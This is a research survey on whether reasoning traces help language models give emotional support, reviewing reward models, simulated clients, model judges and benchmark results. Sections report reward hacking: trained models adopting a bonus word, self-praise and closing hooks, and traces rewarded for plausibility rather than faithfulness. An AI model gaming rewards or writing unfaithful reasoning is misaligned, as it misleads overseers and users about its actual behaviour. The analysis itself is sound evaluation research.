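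The reward model gives 0.5 for each step it rates as correct, 0.5 for a reply at least as good as the reference, and 1 for a complete format. Three steps can therefore add three times as much to the reward as the reply, which is surprising because users need good replies. A response with three steps rated correct and a bad reply scores 2.5 out of 3, while one with three steps rated wrong and a good reply scores only 1.5.

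A single model rates both the reasoning and the reply so that its ratings are consistent. Two separate models might give high ratings to reasoning that calls for comfort and to a reply that gives practical advice. GPT-4o checked 1,000 samples and found fewer such mismatches with the single model.

Training also made the replies more repetitive. Wang and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for outputs that resembled the conversation history or other outputs in the group:

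r̃ = r / [(1 + τ · s_history) · (1 + τ · s_group)]

The two s terms measure similarity, and τ is close to 0 for short outputs and close to 1 for long ones. With τ at 1, similarities of 0.4 and 0.6 would reduce a reward of 2.5 to 1.1. Short greetings naturally resemble each other, so a low τ keeps their penalty small.

The table compares versions in two tests with simulated clients. In ESC-Eval, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 score the dialogues. In SAGE, a dialogue succeeds when the simulated client's emotional score rises above 100 and fails when it drops below 10.

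| Version | ESC-Eval average (0–100) | SAGE success | SAGE failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 41.5% | 16.5% |
| Original, prompted to write the steps | 83.8 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 74.0 | 4.5% | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuned, then GRPO | 86.6 | 42.5% | 13.5% |
| The same, with less reward for repetition | 88.9 | 43.5% | 4.5% |

Fine-tuning made the original model much worse, so comparing GRPO with the fine-tuned model overstates the gain from GRPO. Compared with the original model, GRPO alone added 2.4 points on ESC-Eval and raised the SAGE success rate by one percentage point. Reducing the reward for repetition lowered the failure rate much further. Every trained version includes the reasoning steps, so the results do not show whether the reasoning trace helps.

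### Rewarding answers that have a key

Psyche-R1 uses exam questions for reinforcement learning, which avoids the problem of scoring a reply. Dai and colleagues built about 75,000 psychology questions from textbooks, question banks and model-written material. A language model wrote a rationale for each question, and the researchers kept the rationale only if it led to the correct answer. The model then revised the prompt and rationale over three rounds.

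They also took posts and replies from Chinese mental-health communities, removed replies without practical advice, and had language models add empathetic phrases and coping steps. This produced 73,000 dialogues. Training on them may teach the model to give advice too early, when a client has only begun to explain.

Three language models answered all the questions. The 19,000 that every model got wrong were used for GRPO, along with 8,000 existing exam questions. The remaining questions and the dialogues were used for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B. Hard questions suit GRPO because it relies on differences between outputs in a group, and there are no such differences when every output is correct. The same problem occurs when every output is wrong.

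Some questions have several correct options. If the answer is A, C and D, a response of A and C scores two-thirds of a point, while a response of A and B scores −1 because B is wrong.

Psyche-R1 averaged 74.4% on a Chinese counselor exam, compared with 73.0% for the far larger DeepSeek-R1. With partial credit for incomplete answers, DeepSeek-R1 led 79.2% to 77.6%. The next table shows the effect of the rationales.

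| Training data | Case questions | Ethics | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.0% | 73.4% | 63.8% |
| Questions and answers | 48.3% | 81.9% | 71.2% |
| With rationales | 55.3% | 85.1% | 75.6% |
| With revised rationales | 67.1% | 86.1% | 79.1% |

This comparison isolates the effect of the rationales fairly well, and they helped in every category. The 67.1% for case questions looks wrong, though. The main results are 63.3% for case questions with one correct option and 56.3% for those with several, so the combined figure should lie between them.

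Answering exam questions is also very different from counseling. In a separate test, GPT-4o rated replies to 200 counseling examples. Psyche-R1 scored 2.33 for emotional empathy and its original model scored 1.52, but the test didn't include a version of Psyche-R1 trained without rationales. The dialogues may account for the improvement, especially since the paper describes rationales only for the questions.

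### When a fixed trace is too rigid

A trace with fixed steps can lead the model to identify a problem where there isn't one. In one of PEER's annotation examples, a person who is lonely over the holidays thanks a supporter for suggesting online games and says they will look into it now. GPT-4o still filled in all three steps, describing the person as lonely and sad and recommending more reassurance. Annotators marked every step false and preferred the reply that only wished the person a pleasant day.

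One solution is to teach the model to reason fully only when a turn calls for it. Ji and colleagues kept strategy annotations for about 5,000 examples, favoring difficult strategies, and removed them from the rest of the fine-tuning data. Choosing the examples at random instead lowered emotion accuracy from 57.6% to 56.1%, but this comparison does not test whether the model learned when to skip the reasoning.

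Another solution is to let the number of steps vary. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, from several of CARE's researchers, keeps the four-part trace but allows a reply to use more than one strategy. In the All-in-One version, the model writes one trace, then lists each strategy with its part of the reply. In the One-by-One version, the model reasons, chooses a strategy, writes that part of the reply and decides whether to continue. In the cancelled dinner example, the One-by-One model might first reflect the client's shame, then reason again and ask what happened beforehand.

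The reward measures how closely the sequence of strategies matches the human supporter's:

LR = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer sequence)

If the supporter reflected a feeling and then asked a question, a model that only asks a question needs one edit, so it scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. One-by-One gets another point for stopping at the right time. The wording of the reply does not affect the score.

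| Version | Exact match with the supporter's strategies | Success with a simulated client |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy, no trace | 25.2% | 13.9% |
| All-in-One, no trace | 23.6% | 17.7% |
| All-in-One, with trace | 29.7% | 32.3% |
| All-in-One, with trace and GRPO | 30.0% | 34.6% |
| One-by-One, no trace | 25.0% | 16.2% |
| One-by-One, with trace | 29.6% | 26.2% |
| One-by-One, with trace and GRPO | 33.5% | 40.0% |

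Allowing the model to use several strategies in a reply made little difference unless it also reasoned. Even after GRPO, only about 8% of the model's replies used more than one strategy, compared with 19% of the human replies.

The versions with traces had about four times as many training examples, because four teacher models each wrote traces for the same replies. The study also tested one teacher at a time. With traces from DeepSeek-R1 alone, All-in-One matched the supporter's strategies 28.5% of the time, which preserved about four-fifths of the gain. This is the clearest evidence among these systems that training on traces can help a model choose a support strategy, although the test with simulated clients did not include single-teacher versions.

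One-by-One reasons again before each part of a reply, which makes it more flexible than All-in-One. GPT-5, which played the client and judged success, favored One-by-One, but three professional annotators who ranked 50 dialogues preferred All-in-One, with an average rank of 1.66 against 2.00.

### Why rewarding a trace can make it more plausible without making it more faithful

A reward model that scores a reasoning trace takes the conversation, the trace and perhaps the reply as input, but not the computation that produced the reply. It can therefore assess whether the trace makes sense, but not whether it is an accurate account of what led the dialogue model to its reply.

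Suppose a model asks the client what happened before they cancelled, mainly because its training replies often end with a question. A trace giving that reason would be faithful but would probably score badly. A trace that read "The client feels ashamed, so I should explore what happened" would score well. Training would make the second trace more common even if shame did not influence the reply. Checking that the trace and reply agree does not solve this, because an invented reason can also fit the reply.

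Scoring the reasoning trace can make it more accurate about the client if the reward model detects its mistakes. PEER's reward model caught 67% of incorrect analyses of the conversation, 43% of incorrect strategy choices and only 30% of incorrect readings of emotion. The other 70% of incorrect readings would earn the same half point as correct ones, so training can teach the model to make the kinds of mistakes the reward model misses.

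## How is the quality of a counseling reply measured?

Like reward models, many tests of finished models rely on a language model's scores, so they can have the same weaknesses. Other tests compare each reply with one a counselor wrote, or count what the counselor does during a session.

### Similarity to a counselor's reply

The easiest test to run compares the model's reply with what a human counselor said at the same point. For the client who cancelled on friends, for example, the counselor's reply might be "You feel you let them down, and it keeps happening." ROUGE-L, which Yao and colleagues also used, finds the longest word sequence shared by the two replies and gives a score from 0 to 100 based on how much of each reply that sequence covers.

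| Model's reply | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| "You let them down, and it keeps happening." | 89 |
| "What happened before you cancelled?" | 13 |

The first reply leaves out two words and turns a reflection into an accusation. The second is a sensible question but shares only the word "you" with the reference.

Yang and colleagues report that replies guided by MIThinker scored only 18.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the counselor's reply. This doesn't mean that most of the replies were bad, since many other replies can be as good as the counselor's. Metrics based on embeddings score paraphrases higher, but they can still give a good question a low score when the counselor offered a reflection, because the two differ in meaning.

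### Counting what the counselor does

Motivational interviewing has its own coding manual, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). Coders label what the counselor does, such as asking an open question or making a complex reflection (one that adds meaning to what the client said). Yang and colleagues used five measures from MITI and a related manual.

| Measure | Proficient | Expert | Good human sessions | GPT-4o, plain prompt |
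|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | over 1 | over 2 | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| Questions that are open | over 50% | over 70% | 52.1% | 91.7% |
| Reflections that are complex | over 40% | over 50% | 51.4% | 18.9% |
| Replies consistent with the method | over 80% | over 90% | 82.4% | 84.3% |
| Counselor's share of the talking | under 60% | under 50% | 53.4% | 42.7% |

GPT-4o meets the expert standard for open questions and talking time, but it asks more than three questions for every reflection. A session can therefore score well on one measure and still be poor. The counts also don't measure whether a reflection describes the client accurately. A classifier assigned the labels in this study, and its test accuracy was slightly over 70%, so many individual labels may be wrong.

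MITI also has four global ratings, each from 1 to 5 for the whole session:

- **Cultivating change talk:** drawing out the client's own reasons to change.
- **Softening sustain talk:** not encouraging the client's arguments for staying the same.
- **Partnership:** working with the client as an equal.
- **Empathy:** trying to understand the client's point of view.

GPT-4o, as the judge, gave poor human sessions about 2 on each rating and good ones about 4, so it can evidently tell very good sessions from very bad ones. But its ratings of the two best GPT-4o counselors, which used MIThinker and CAMI, differed by at most 0.04, too little to choose between them.

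### Fidelity to a therapy, and empathy

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) aims to change how people relate to difficult thoughts rather than remove them. The ACT Fidelity Measure rates how closely a therapist follows this approach. In *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) compared six versions of a small model using this measure and the Therapist Empathy Scale, which can be used for any kind of therapy.

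The fidelity total is the sum of four subscales for behavior that fits ACT. It excludes four other subscales for behavior that conflicts with ACT, so a therapist who does both can still score well. The empathy score is the average of nine items. Higher scores are better on both measures.

Differences between versions are easiest to judge against the spread between sessions. The six versions averaged between 22.1 and 29.6 for fidelity, and between 4.7 and 5.8 for empathy. A difference of 2.7 points in fidelity is about half a standard deviation, so many sessions from the weaker version would still score higher than sessions from the stronger one.

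The same model judge scored both empathy and fidelity, and its empathy scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.87 with three of the four fidelity subscales. Tahir warns that using the same judge may have inflated these correlations. If warm wording raises both scores, improvements on both scales should count as one finding.

### The Sentient score

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, combined the client and the judge in one model. Their test, called SAGE, gives a language model a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen. The simulated client also has an emotion score, which changes after every reply:

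(e_t, h_t) = f(S, c, e_{t−1})

S is the client's description, c is the conversation so far and e_{t−1} is the previous score. The model reasons about how the latest reply would make the client feel, then produces a new score e_t and inner thoughts h_t. It then reasons a second time, using e_t and h_t, to write the client's next message.

Suppose the client who cancelled on friends starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and wants someone to listen. After advice about coffee, the model might write "They didn't even ask why" and lower the score to 42. After a reflection and a question, it might raise the score to 57. The result is the score at the end of the conversation. An average of 60 is the mean final score of the simulated clients, not the percentage of people who felt better.

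The final scores correlated at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship, and at 0.79 with ratings of dialogue quality. DeepSeek-V3 played the clients in place of humans, completed the questionnaire by reading the clients' inner thoughts, and rated the dialogues, so both correlations mostly show that DeepSeek-V3's outputs are consistent with each other.

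A more informative check used four human annotators, who read 100 dialogue contexts and predicted whether the client's score should go up or down. They agreed with the model 85% of the time and with each other 79%. This agreement supports the direction of the model's score changes but not their size, and the annotators were guessing about someone else's feelings.

A SAGE score depends heavily on which model plays the client. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o in that role, the average score of the tested models rose from 46.5 to 64.8. GPT-4o gave credit for generic reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!" The ranking of the tested models changed much less, but their scores are comparable only when the same model plays the client.

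A further problem arises when developers train and test on the same simulator. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) used the final SAGE score as the reward for reinforcement learning, and its best model's test score rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The same model scored 59.6 with a client that revealed less and accepted fewer of the supporter's strategies. A harder client should lower any model's score, so some of that drop is expected. Testing the model from before training with the harder client too would have shown how much of the improvement carried over.

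### Are simulated clients too easy to help?

Simulated clients tend to explain themselves quickly and cooperate. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that model clients in online counseling role-plays described their problems sooner and in a more structured way than human role-players. Counselors responded by reflecting facts, but did more to guide the conversation with the human role-players. Experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) called another simulated client too agreeable, shallow and grammatically polished.

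Real sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy also show more emotional variability than generated ones, according to *Feel the Difference?* (2025). *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports a similar problem in general chat, where simulated users are easier to satisfy than real ones and give much more positive feedback.

A simulated client can be realistic without being difficult. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees rated the simulator in *SimAI* (2026) 4.60 on average for authenticity but only 3.63 for how much it challenged the counselor. Raters with two years of experience or less found it more challenging than more experienced raters did.

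Easy clients can hide weaknesses in the model being tested. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) replaced the clients of an earlier benchmark with a more diverse set. With the new clients, the supporters' average score for identification, one of five support skills, fell by 0.73 points on a 1-to-5 scale in a model judge's ratings and by 1.17 in those of two graduate students in clinical psychology. The larger drop in the students' ratings suggests that the model judge underestimated the weakness.

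One remedy is to give the simulated client a chain of thought. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), the client reasons about its motives for resisting before it answers the counselor.

### Do model judges agree with clinicians?

In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) compared four model judges with three experts trained in psychiatry. For each of 1,000 opening messages, all seven rated ten replies, one written by a human and nine by different models.

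The researchers measured consistency with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means that judge and experts rank the models in the same way.

| Quality | Consistency with experts | Judges' average score compared with experts' (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.25 to 0.77 higher |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | from 0.14 lower to 0.46 higher |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.58 to 0.82 higher |
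| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.25 higher |

The low figures for safety may partly reflect a lack of variation, since the experts gave all nine models averages between 4.46 and 4.96. The high figures come from comparing each model's average over 1,000 replies, so random errors cancel out. A judge could therefore rank nine models well and still be unreliable at choosing the better of two replies to one client, which a reward in GRPO requires.

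Other comparisons of model judges with experts give mixed results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which the correlation between the two ran from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Open-ended counseling was near the bottom of that range, with GPT-4o at 0.48 in one study. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) is more favorable. Its two model judges rated whether replies soothed, reframed or endorsed, and their agreement with the average of two experts was a kappa of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

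Model judges are also unreliable when they rate simulated clients. In *PatientAct* (2026), GPT-5.4's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.09 to 0.29 on the qualities where it did worst.

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) is the most direct test of whole counseling sessions. Fifteen counseling experts and four recent models rated 18 simulated sessions in Japanese. GPT-4 Turbo had only a minimal instruction in six sessions, and in another six it followed a structured prompt that required two reflections before each question. The table gives the average ratings for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 5.

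| Rater | Minimal prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 |

All four judges gave scores that were far too high, which would be easy to correct by subtracting a constant. The bigger problem is that GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 gave clearly higher scores to the sessions the experts considered worse. The judges did better on narrower questions. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's average score for partnership was almost identical to the experts'.

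The reasons the judges gave suggest what went wrong. The judges often praised a respectful tone, a coherent structure and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts criticized shallow reflections and too much direction. Running a judge several times doesn't solve this, because it can repeat the same mistake.

The experts' ratings are also an imperfect standard. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26 on most scales and 0.03 for softening sustain talk, which was scarce because the simulated clients rarely resisted. Averaging the panel's ratings raised reliability to around 0.8 on the other scales, so studies with only two or three raters have a much weaker standard. Licensed clinicians also rated chatbot safety inconsistently in an early trial of the test described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025).

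### How length could pass for better reasoning

A judge that favors long replies could make reasoning look useful when it isn't. In the example of the client who cancelled on friends, the 19-word direct reply offers sympathy and suggests coffee, while the 29-word reply written after a trace reflects the client's feeling and asks what happened. If a judge scored them 3.0 and 4.0 out of 5, the developer would conclude that reasoning improved the reply by a full point, even if the extra length earned the higher score.

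To check this, the developer pads the advice to 29 words by adding "it sounds so hard" and "or perhaps a short walk together". They also shorten the other reply to 19 words: "It sounds like you feel bad about letting them down again. What was going on just before you cancelled?" The scores below are invented.

| Reply | 19 words | 29 words |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy and advice | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Reflection and question | 3.1 | 4.0 |

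At either length, the reflection and question add only 0.1 points to the judge's score, and the ten extra words add the other 0.9. The score would therefore be poor evidence that the reasoned reply is better, though a counselor might well agree that it is.

In the RLVER experiments, both prompts asked for a casual tone, but only the prompt for models without reasoning asked for brief replies, so reply length could have affected the comparison. Wang and colleagues argue that length does not explain the reasoning models' higher scores, because those models often generated fewer tokens during training. This makes a simple length effect less likely, but giving both groups the same length instructions would have been a stronger test.

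### Transcripts and trials

An expert reading a transcript can spot premature advice or a missed risk, but can't see whether the client felt less depressed a month later. A randomized trial can measure this. Researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot or a comparison group, and both groups complete the same symptom questionnaire before and after the trial. A session that experts rate highly may not reduce symptoms.

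A trial's comparison group determines what the trial can show about reasoning. If one group uses a chatbot and the other waits for treatment, any benefit could come from the reasoning, the replies, the regular attention or the expectation of getting better. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, both groups would need to use the same model, with reasoning switched on for only one group and replies kept to a similar length. The studies of Empathy-R1, CARE, PEER, PsyLLM and MIThinker instead relied on simulated clients, model judges and people who rated replies meant for someone else.

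Such a trial would need many participants. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations in symptoms, each group needs roughly:

n = 16 / d²

A trial needs 64 people per group to detect a moderate difference of 0.5 standard deviations, and 400 per group to detect a small difference of 0.2. Two versions of the same chatbot would probably differ only slightly, so a trial of reasoning traces could easily need 800 people in total. Tahir ran 900 simulated sessions without recruiting any clients.

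## Does reasoning first produce better conversational replies?

To test whether reasoning improves replies, researchers need two versions of a model that differ only in whether they write a reasoning trace first. They can train the same model with and without traces, or switch reasoning on and off in a finished model. Models trained with traces have usually replied better than those trained without them, sometimes by a wide margin. Switching reasoning on in a finished model has mostly made little difference to emotional support.

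### General chat

Bhaskar and colleagues ran the most closely matched comparisons, in 40 training runs with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In their method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), the model writes a reasoning trace and then a response, and a reward model scores only the response. Each RLMT model had a counterpart that never wrote traces. In most pairs, both models first trained on the same Gemini responses, but the simulated traces were removed for the counterpart. Both then trained on about 7,500 requests from real users, with the same reward model and algorithm.

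The table shows the average score on three chat benchmarks, first without traces and then with them. Model judges score all three. Scores on one benchmark range from −100 to 100, so an average can be negative. DPO, or direct preference optimization, is another method that learns from pairs of outputs. "Instruct" models had learned to follow instructions before the experiment.

| Starting model | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
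|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.1 → 30.1 | 37.4 → 42.7 | 35.8 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 21.3 → 26.9 | 28.6 → 34.3 | 31.8 → 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.3 → 21.7 | 25.2 → 25.2 | 32.1 → 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0 → 25.7 | 26.5 → 29.4 | 31.0 → 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no fine-tuning first | −24.0 → −21.1 | 7.3 → 13.4 | 9.8 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning first | 0.9 → 3.7 | −22.0 → −19.4 | 23.5 → 29.0 |

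Traces raised the average in 17 of the 18 pairs and made no difference in the other. The pairs are not independent, because they share the same user requests and benchmarks, but a few lucky training runs could hardly produce such a consistent pattern.

There is much less evidence from human raters. In a blind ranking of responses to 50 requests, Llama 3.1 8B trained with traces beat its counterpart 62% of the time. With so few requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 74%. The two models' responses were about equally long, so length probably doesn't explain the preference.

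The gains did not extend to every test. With GRPO, traces lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a general-knowledge exam from 72.8 to 67.3, and Llama 3.1 8B's score for creative writing from 84.2 to 80.9. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which gained the most in chat, solved 45.2% of a set of hard math problems with traces and 50.6% without. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the lack of progress in math to the reward model, which was trained mostly on general chat.

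Models trained with traces also learned to exploit a flaw in the reward faster. When the researchers added a bonus for using the word "absolutely", 96% of outputs with traces contained it after 70 training steps, compared with 19% without. By step 100, both were at about 95%. Under the ordinary reward, training with traces increased the share of responses containing self-praise by 22 percentage points, compared with 11 points without traces. It also led to slightly more closing hooks, such as an offer of further tips. If the model judges scored these features higher, some of the gain in chat came from habits a client would not value.

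Learning to reason about mathematics did not have the same effect. The researchers took the Llama 3.1 8B model that had already learned to write traces and gave it further reinforcement learning on either chat requests or math problems. Training on chat requests raised its score on AlpacaEval 2, one of the three benchmarks, from 29.7 to 52.3, while training on math problems lowered it to 28.5. This fits the low chat scores of the published math-trained models described earlier. A developer choosing a model for a support chatbot therefore learns little from knowing that it is a reasoning model.

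### Emotional support with a simulated client

The chat benchmarks contain requests for things like meal plans and essay outlines, and few resemble a conversation with someone in distress. In RLVER, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on emotional support, using the simulated client's final emotion score as the reward. They trained it with and without reasoning traces under two algorithms, and tested each version on 100 support scenarios and on casual chat.

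| Version | Emotion score | Success | Failure | Casual chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO without traces | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO with traces | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO without traces | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with traces | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |

Reasoning traces added 17.5 points under PPO but only 3.7 under GRPO. Training without traces achieved 73% of the total gain over the original model under PPO and 94% under GRPO.

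The PPO difference may be partly due to a training failure. The version without traces collapsed during its run and ended at 56.7 on a sample of 30 scenarios, while the version with traces reached 79.7. A developer would probably notice the collapse and use GRPO instead. With the better algorithm for each version, the version with traces scores 79.2 and the version without them scores 68.3, a gap of 10.9 points. The GRPO difference is also uncertain, because the paper's text at one point gives 77.7 instead of 72.0 for the version with traces.

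The prompts differed too. Besides asking for brief replies, the prompt without traces encouraged flexible grammar and interjections, while the prompt with traces told the model to consider emotionally intelligent strategies. Replying "Aw, that sucks, they'll get over it!" to the client who cancelled on friends would fit the prompt without traces, but would disappoint someone who wanted to talk. Some of the gap could therefore come from the style instructions or the hint about strategies. Giving both versions the same style instructions and strategy advice would have removed the problem.

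A model judge also rated five skills from 1 to 5. Under PPO, the version with traces did well at recognizing deep emotions (3.56) and finding the client's central concern (3.44). The version without traces was strongest at suggesting what to do (3.77). However, only 15 of the 100 test clients wanted advice on overcoming their difficulties, while others wanted praise, a listener, or help understanding what had happened. The gap might have been smaller if more clients had wanted practical advice.

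Wang and colleagues then repeated the PPO training with their more demanding client, which accepted 33% of the supporter's strategies instead of 52%. They tested every version with both clients.

| Client in training | Client in the test | Without traces | With traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 61.7 | 79.2 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary | Demanding | 47.7 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
| Demanding | Ordinary | 19.8 | 66.4 | 46.6 |
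| Demanding | Demanding | 25.9 | 44.7 | 18.8 |

The paper concludes that models with traces cope better with changes in the client. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that traces seem to have helped the model learn from a demanding client, which gave little away, more than they helped a trained model talk to one. Training with the demanding client nearly tripled the difference traces made on the ordinary test, but the difference shrank when only the test client was demanding. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict client gives a weak model too little feedback to discover what works. The version without traces hardly improved on the original model's 13.3. Since PPO without traces was already unstable with the ordinary client, a GRPO run with the demanding one would have been a useful check.

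### Acceptance and commitment therapy

Tahir compared models with and without reasoning traces across training methods. Mistral-Large generated 100 practice sessions of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT), with a trace before each of the therapist's messages. Tahir kept the best 50 sessions, which contained 1,250 replies, and used them to train Llama 3.2 3B with either supervised fine-tuning or ORPO. Each method produced one version with traces and one without. Tahir also tested the untuned model with and without a prompt that required a trace.

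GPT-5 mini played the same 150 clients for all six versions, in 25-turn sessions. It saw only the replies, so the reasoning traces could not influence how it played the client. The table gives the average ACT fidelity and empathy scores.

| Training | Fidelity without traces | Fidelity with traces | Empathy without traces | Empathy with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.26 | 26.87 | 5.45 | 5.29 |
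| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.12 | 24.79 | 4.72 | 5.07 |
| ORPO | 29.48 | 29.56 | 5.76 | 5.68 |

After supervised fine-tuning, traces raised fidelity by 2.68 points and empathy by 0.35, and both differences were significant. Traces made no significant difference to the untuned model or after ORPO. With 150 clients per version, the margin of error for fidelity is about 1.3 points, so traces are unlikely to raise fidelity after ORPO by as much as they did after supervised fine-tuning.

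Traces also recovered only about half of the fidelity lost in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the untuned model's fidelity by 4.1 points without traces and by 2.1 points with them, so even with traces the fine-tuned model was a worse ACT therapist than the one Tahir started with. ORPO without traces did better than either fine-tuned version, and it would reply sooner because it wouldn't have to generate a trace first.

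Tahir suggests that a fine-tuned model imitates the content of the example replies, and that a trace makes it consider the client's values and its own stance before it answers. A model trained with ORPO has already learned how to respond, so it doesn't need a trace and may even become more didactic with one. The results would fit equally well if the traces helped only by giving the model far more text to learn from, which might have kept it from memorizing 1,250 replies. Training another version on traces shuffled between clients would help distinguish these explanations, because shuffled traces contain as much text but no useful reasoning about the client.

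Reasoning traces appeared to help with some clients and hurt with others. Among grieving clients, they lowered the ORPO model's fidelity by 5.05 points. Among argumentative or resistant clients, they raised the fine-tuned model's fidelity by 3.51 points and lowered the ORPO model's by 1.11. Tahir rightly treats these results as exploratory. If 15 of the 150 clients were grieving, for example, the margin of error would be about 4 points. With many subgroups, some large differences would also appear by chance. The grief result is worth testing with new clients, but it does not justify turning off reasoning whenever a client mentions a death.

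### Switching reasoning on and off

Many recent models can reply with or without reasoning, so researchers can compare the two modes without training anything. Because the parameters stay the same, any difference comes from the reasoning mode.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 models with and without reasoning in emotional support conversations. GPT-5.5 played the client for three turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the conversations from 1 to 10. Reasoning raised the average score by 0.17 points (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.57). Scores rose for five models and fell for six, but none of the declines was statistically significant.

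Three of the gains were significant: 0.33 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.51 for Qwen3.5-27B. Chance alone would rarely produce three such gains among 11 models, so some models may really benefit even though the average gain is small. The Qwen result may be unreliable, because smaller Qwen3.5 models, including this one, sometimes include their reasoning in the reply by mistake. This would distort the comparison if it happened more often in one mode than in the other.

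Huang and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that reasoning makes support worse after the difference disappeared in a test that changed only the reasoning mode. They had based the claim on three reasoning models that scored about two points lower than chat models from the same companies. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, scored 1.92 points below DeepSeek-V3.2. But the models in each pair also differed in age and training.

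Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than changing the reasoning mode. GPT-5 tended to give advice when the client wanted to be heard. When the prompt told it to reflect and validate unless the client asked for advice, its score for holding back advice rose by 3.46 points. The gain was 1.50 and 1.67 points with two other models as judges, well above the average effect of reasoning. An instruction like this is probably worth trying first for a developer worried about premature advice.

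*JaleesBench* (2026) found even smaller differences in a test of whether models make good spiritual company. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B's score went from −0.34 to −0.30, GLM-5.1's from −0.18 to −0.17 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.23 to 0.20, all within the margin of error. The reasoning switch did work, since Gemma solved a classic reasoning puzzle only with reasoning on. The paper argues that the models had not recognized what kind of conversation they were in, and that reasoning more from that mistake leads to the same counsel. In the cancelled dinner example, a model that mistakes the message for a scheduling problem can reason at length about smaller plans and still miss the shame.

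These tests are cleaner than comparisons between different models, but turning reasoning "off" does not always eliminate it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3 Flash still does a little reasoning at its lowest setting, and that providers' lightest settings use very different numbers of reasoning tokens. A small difference in results between modes may therefore mean either that the extra reasoning did not help or that the model did little extra reasoning.

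Further training can also blur the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning modes. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) applied reinforcement learning with reasoning off to models that have both modes. Much of the resulting improvement came from the models' usual reasoning behavior appearing in the non-reasoning mode. Such a model would be a poor baseline because it still reasons to some extent. RLMT and RLVER mostly avoid this problem because the models they started from had no separate reasoning mode.

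### Understanding people and playing characters

Reasoning might help a model understand someone without improving what it says to them. *PerSo* (2026) tested only understanding, by asking Qwen3.5 models about the people in persuasive conversations. Reasoning raised accuracy on emotions from 35.75% to 41.25% for the 35-billion-parameter version and from 41.0% to 48.75% for the 397-billion-parameter version. But all three versions tested did slightly worse on beliefs with reasoning, and the 35-billion-parameter version dropped from 73.75% to 66.5% on intentions. The paper suggests that emotions are more ambiguous than beliefs, which people tend to state openly, so further reasoning about beliefs only complicates the answer.

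*Task Complexity Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in labeling texts. With reasoning, the average score fell from 91.5 to 86.7 for judging the sentiment of film reviews but rose from 36.6 to 38.6 for choosing among fine-grained emotions. These averages combine models that had reasoning switched on with models distilled from reasoning models, so they do not show the effect of switching reasoning on by itself.

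For the client who cancelled on friends, both studies suggest that a reasoning trace helps more with inferring an unstated feeling than with repeating what the client said. Even then, the gain is modest, and the larger Qwen3.5 model still misidentified more than half of the emotions.

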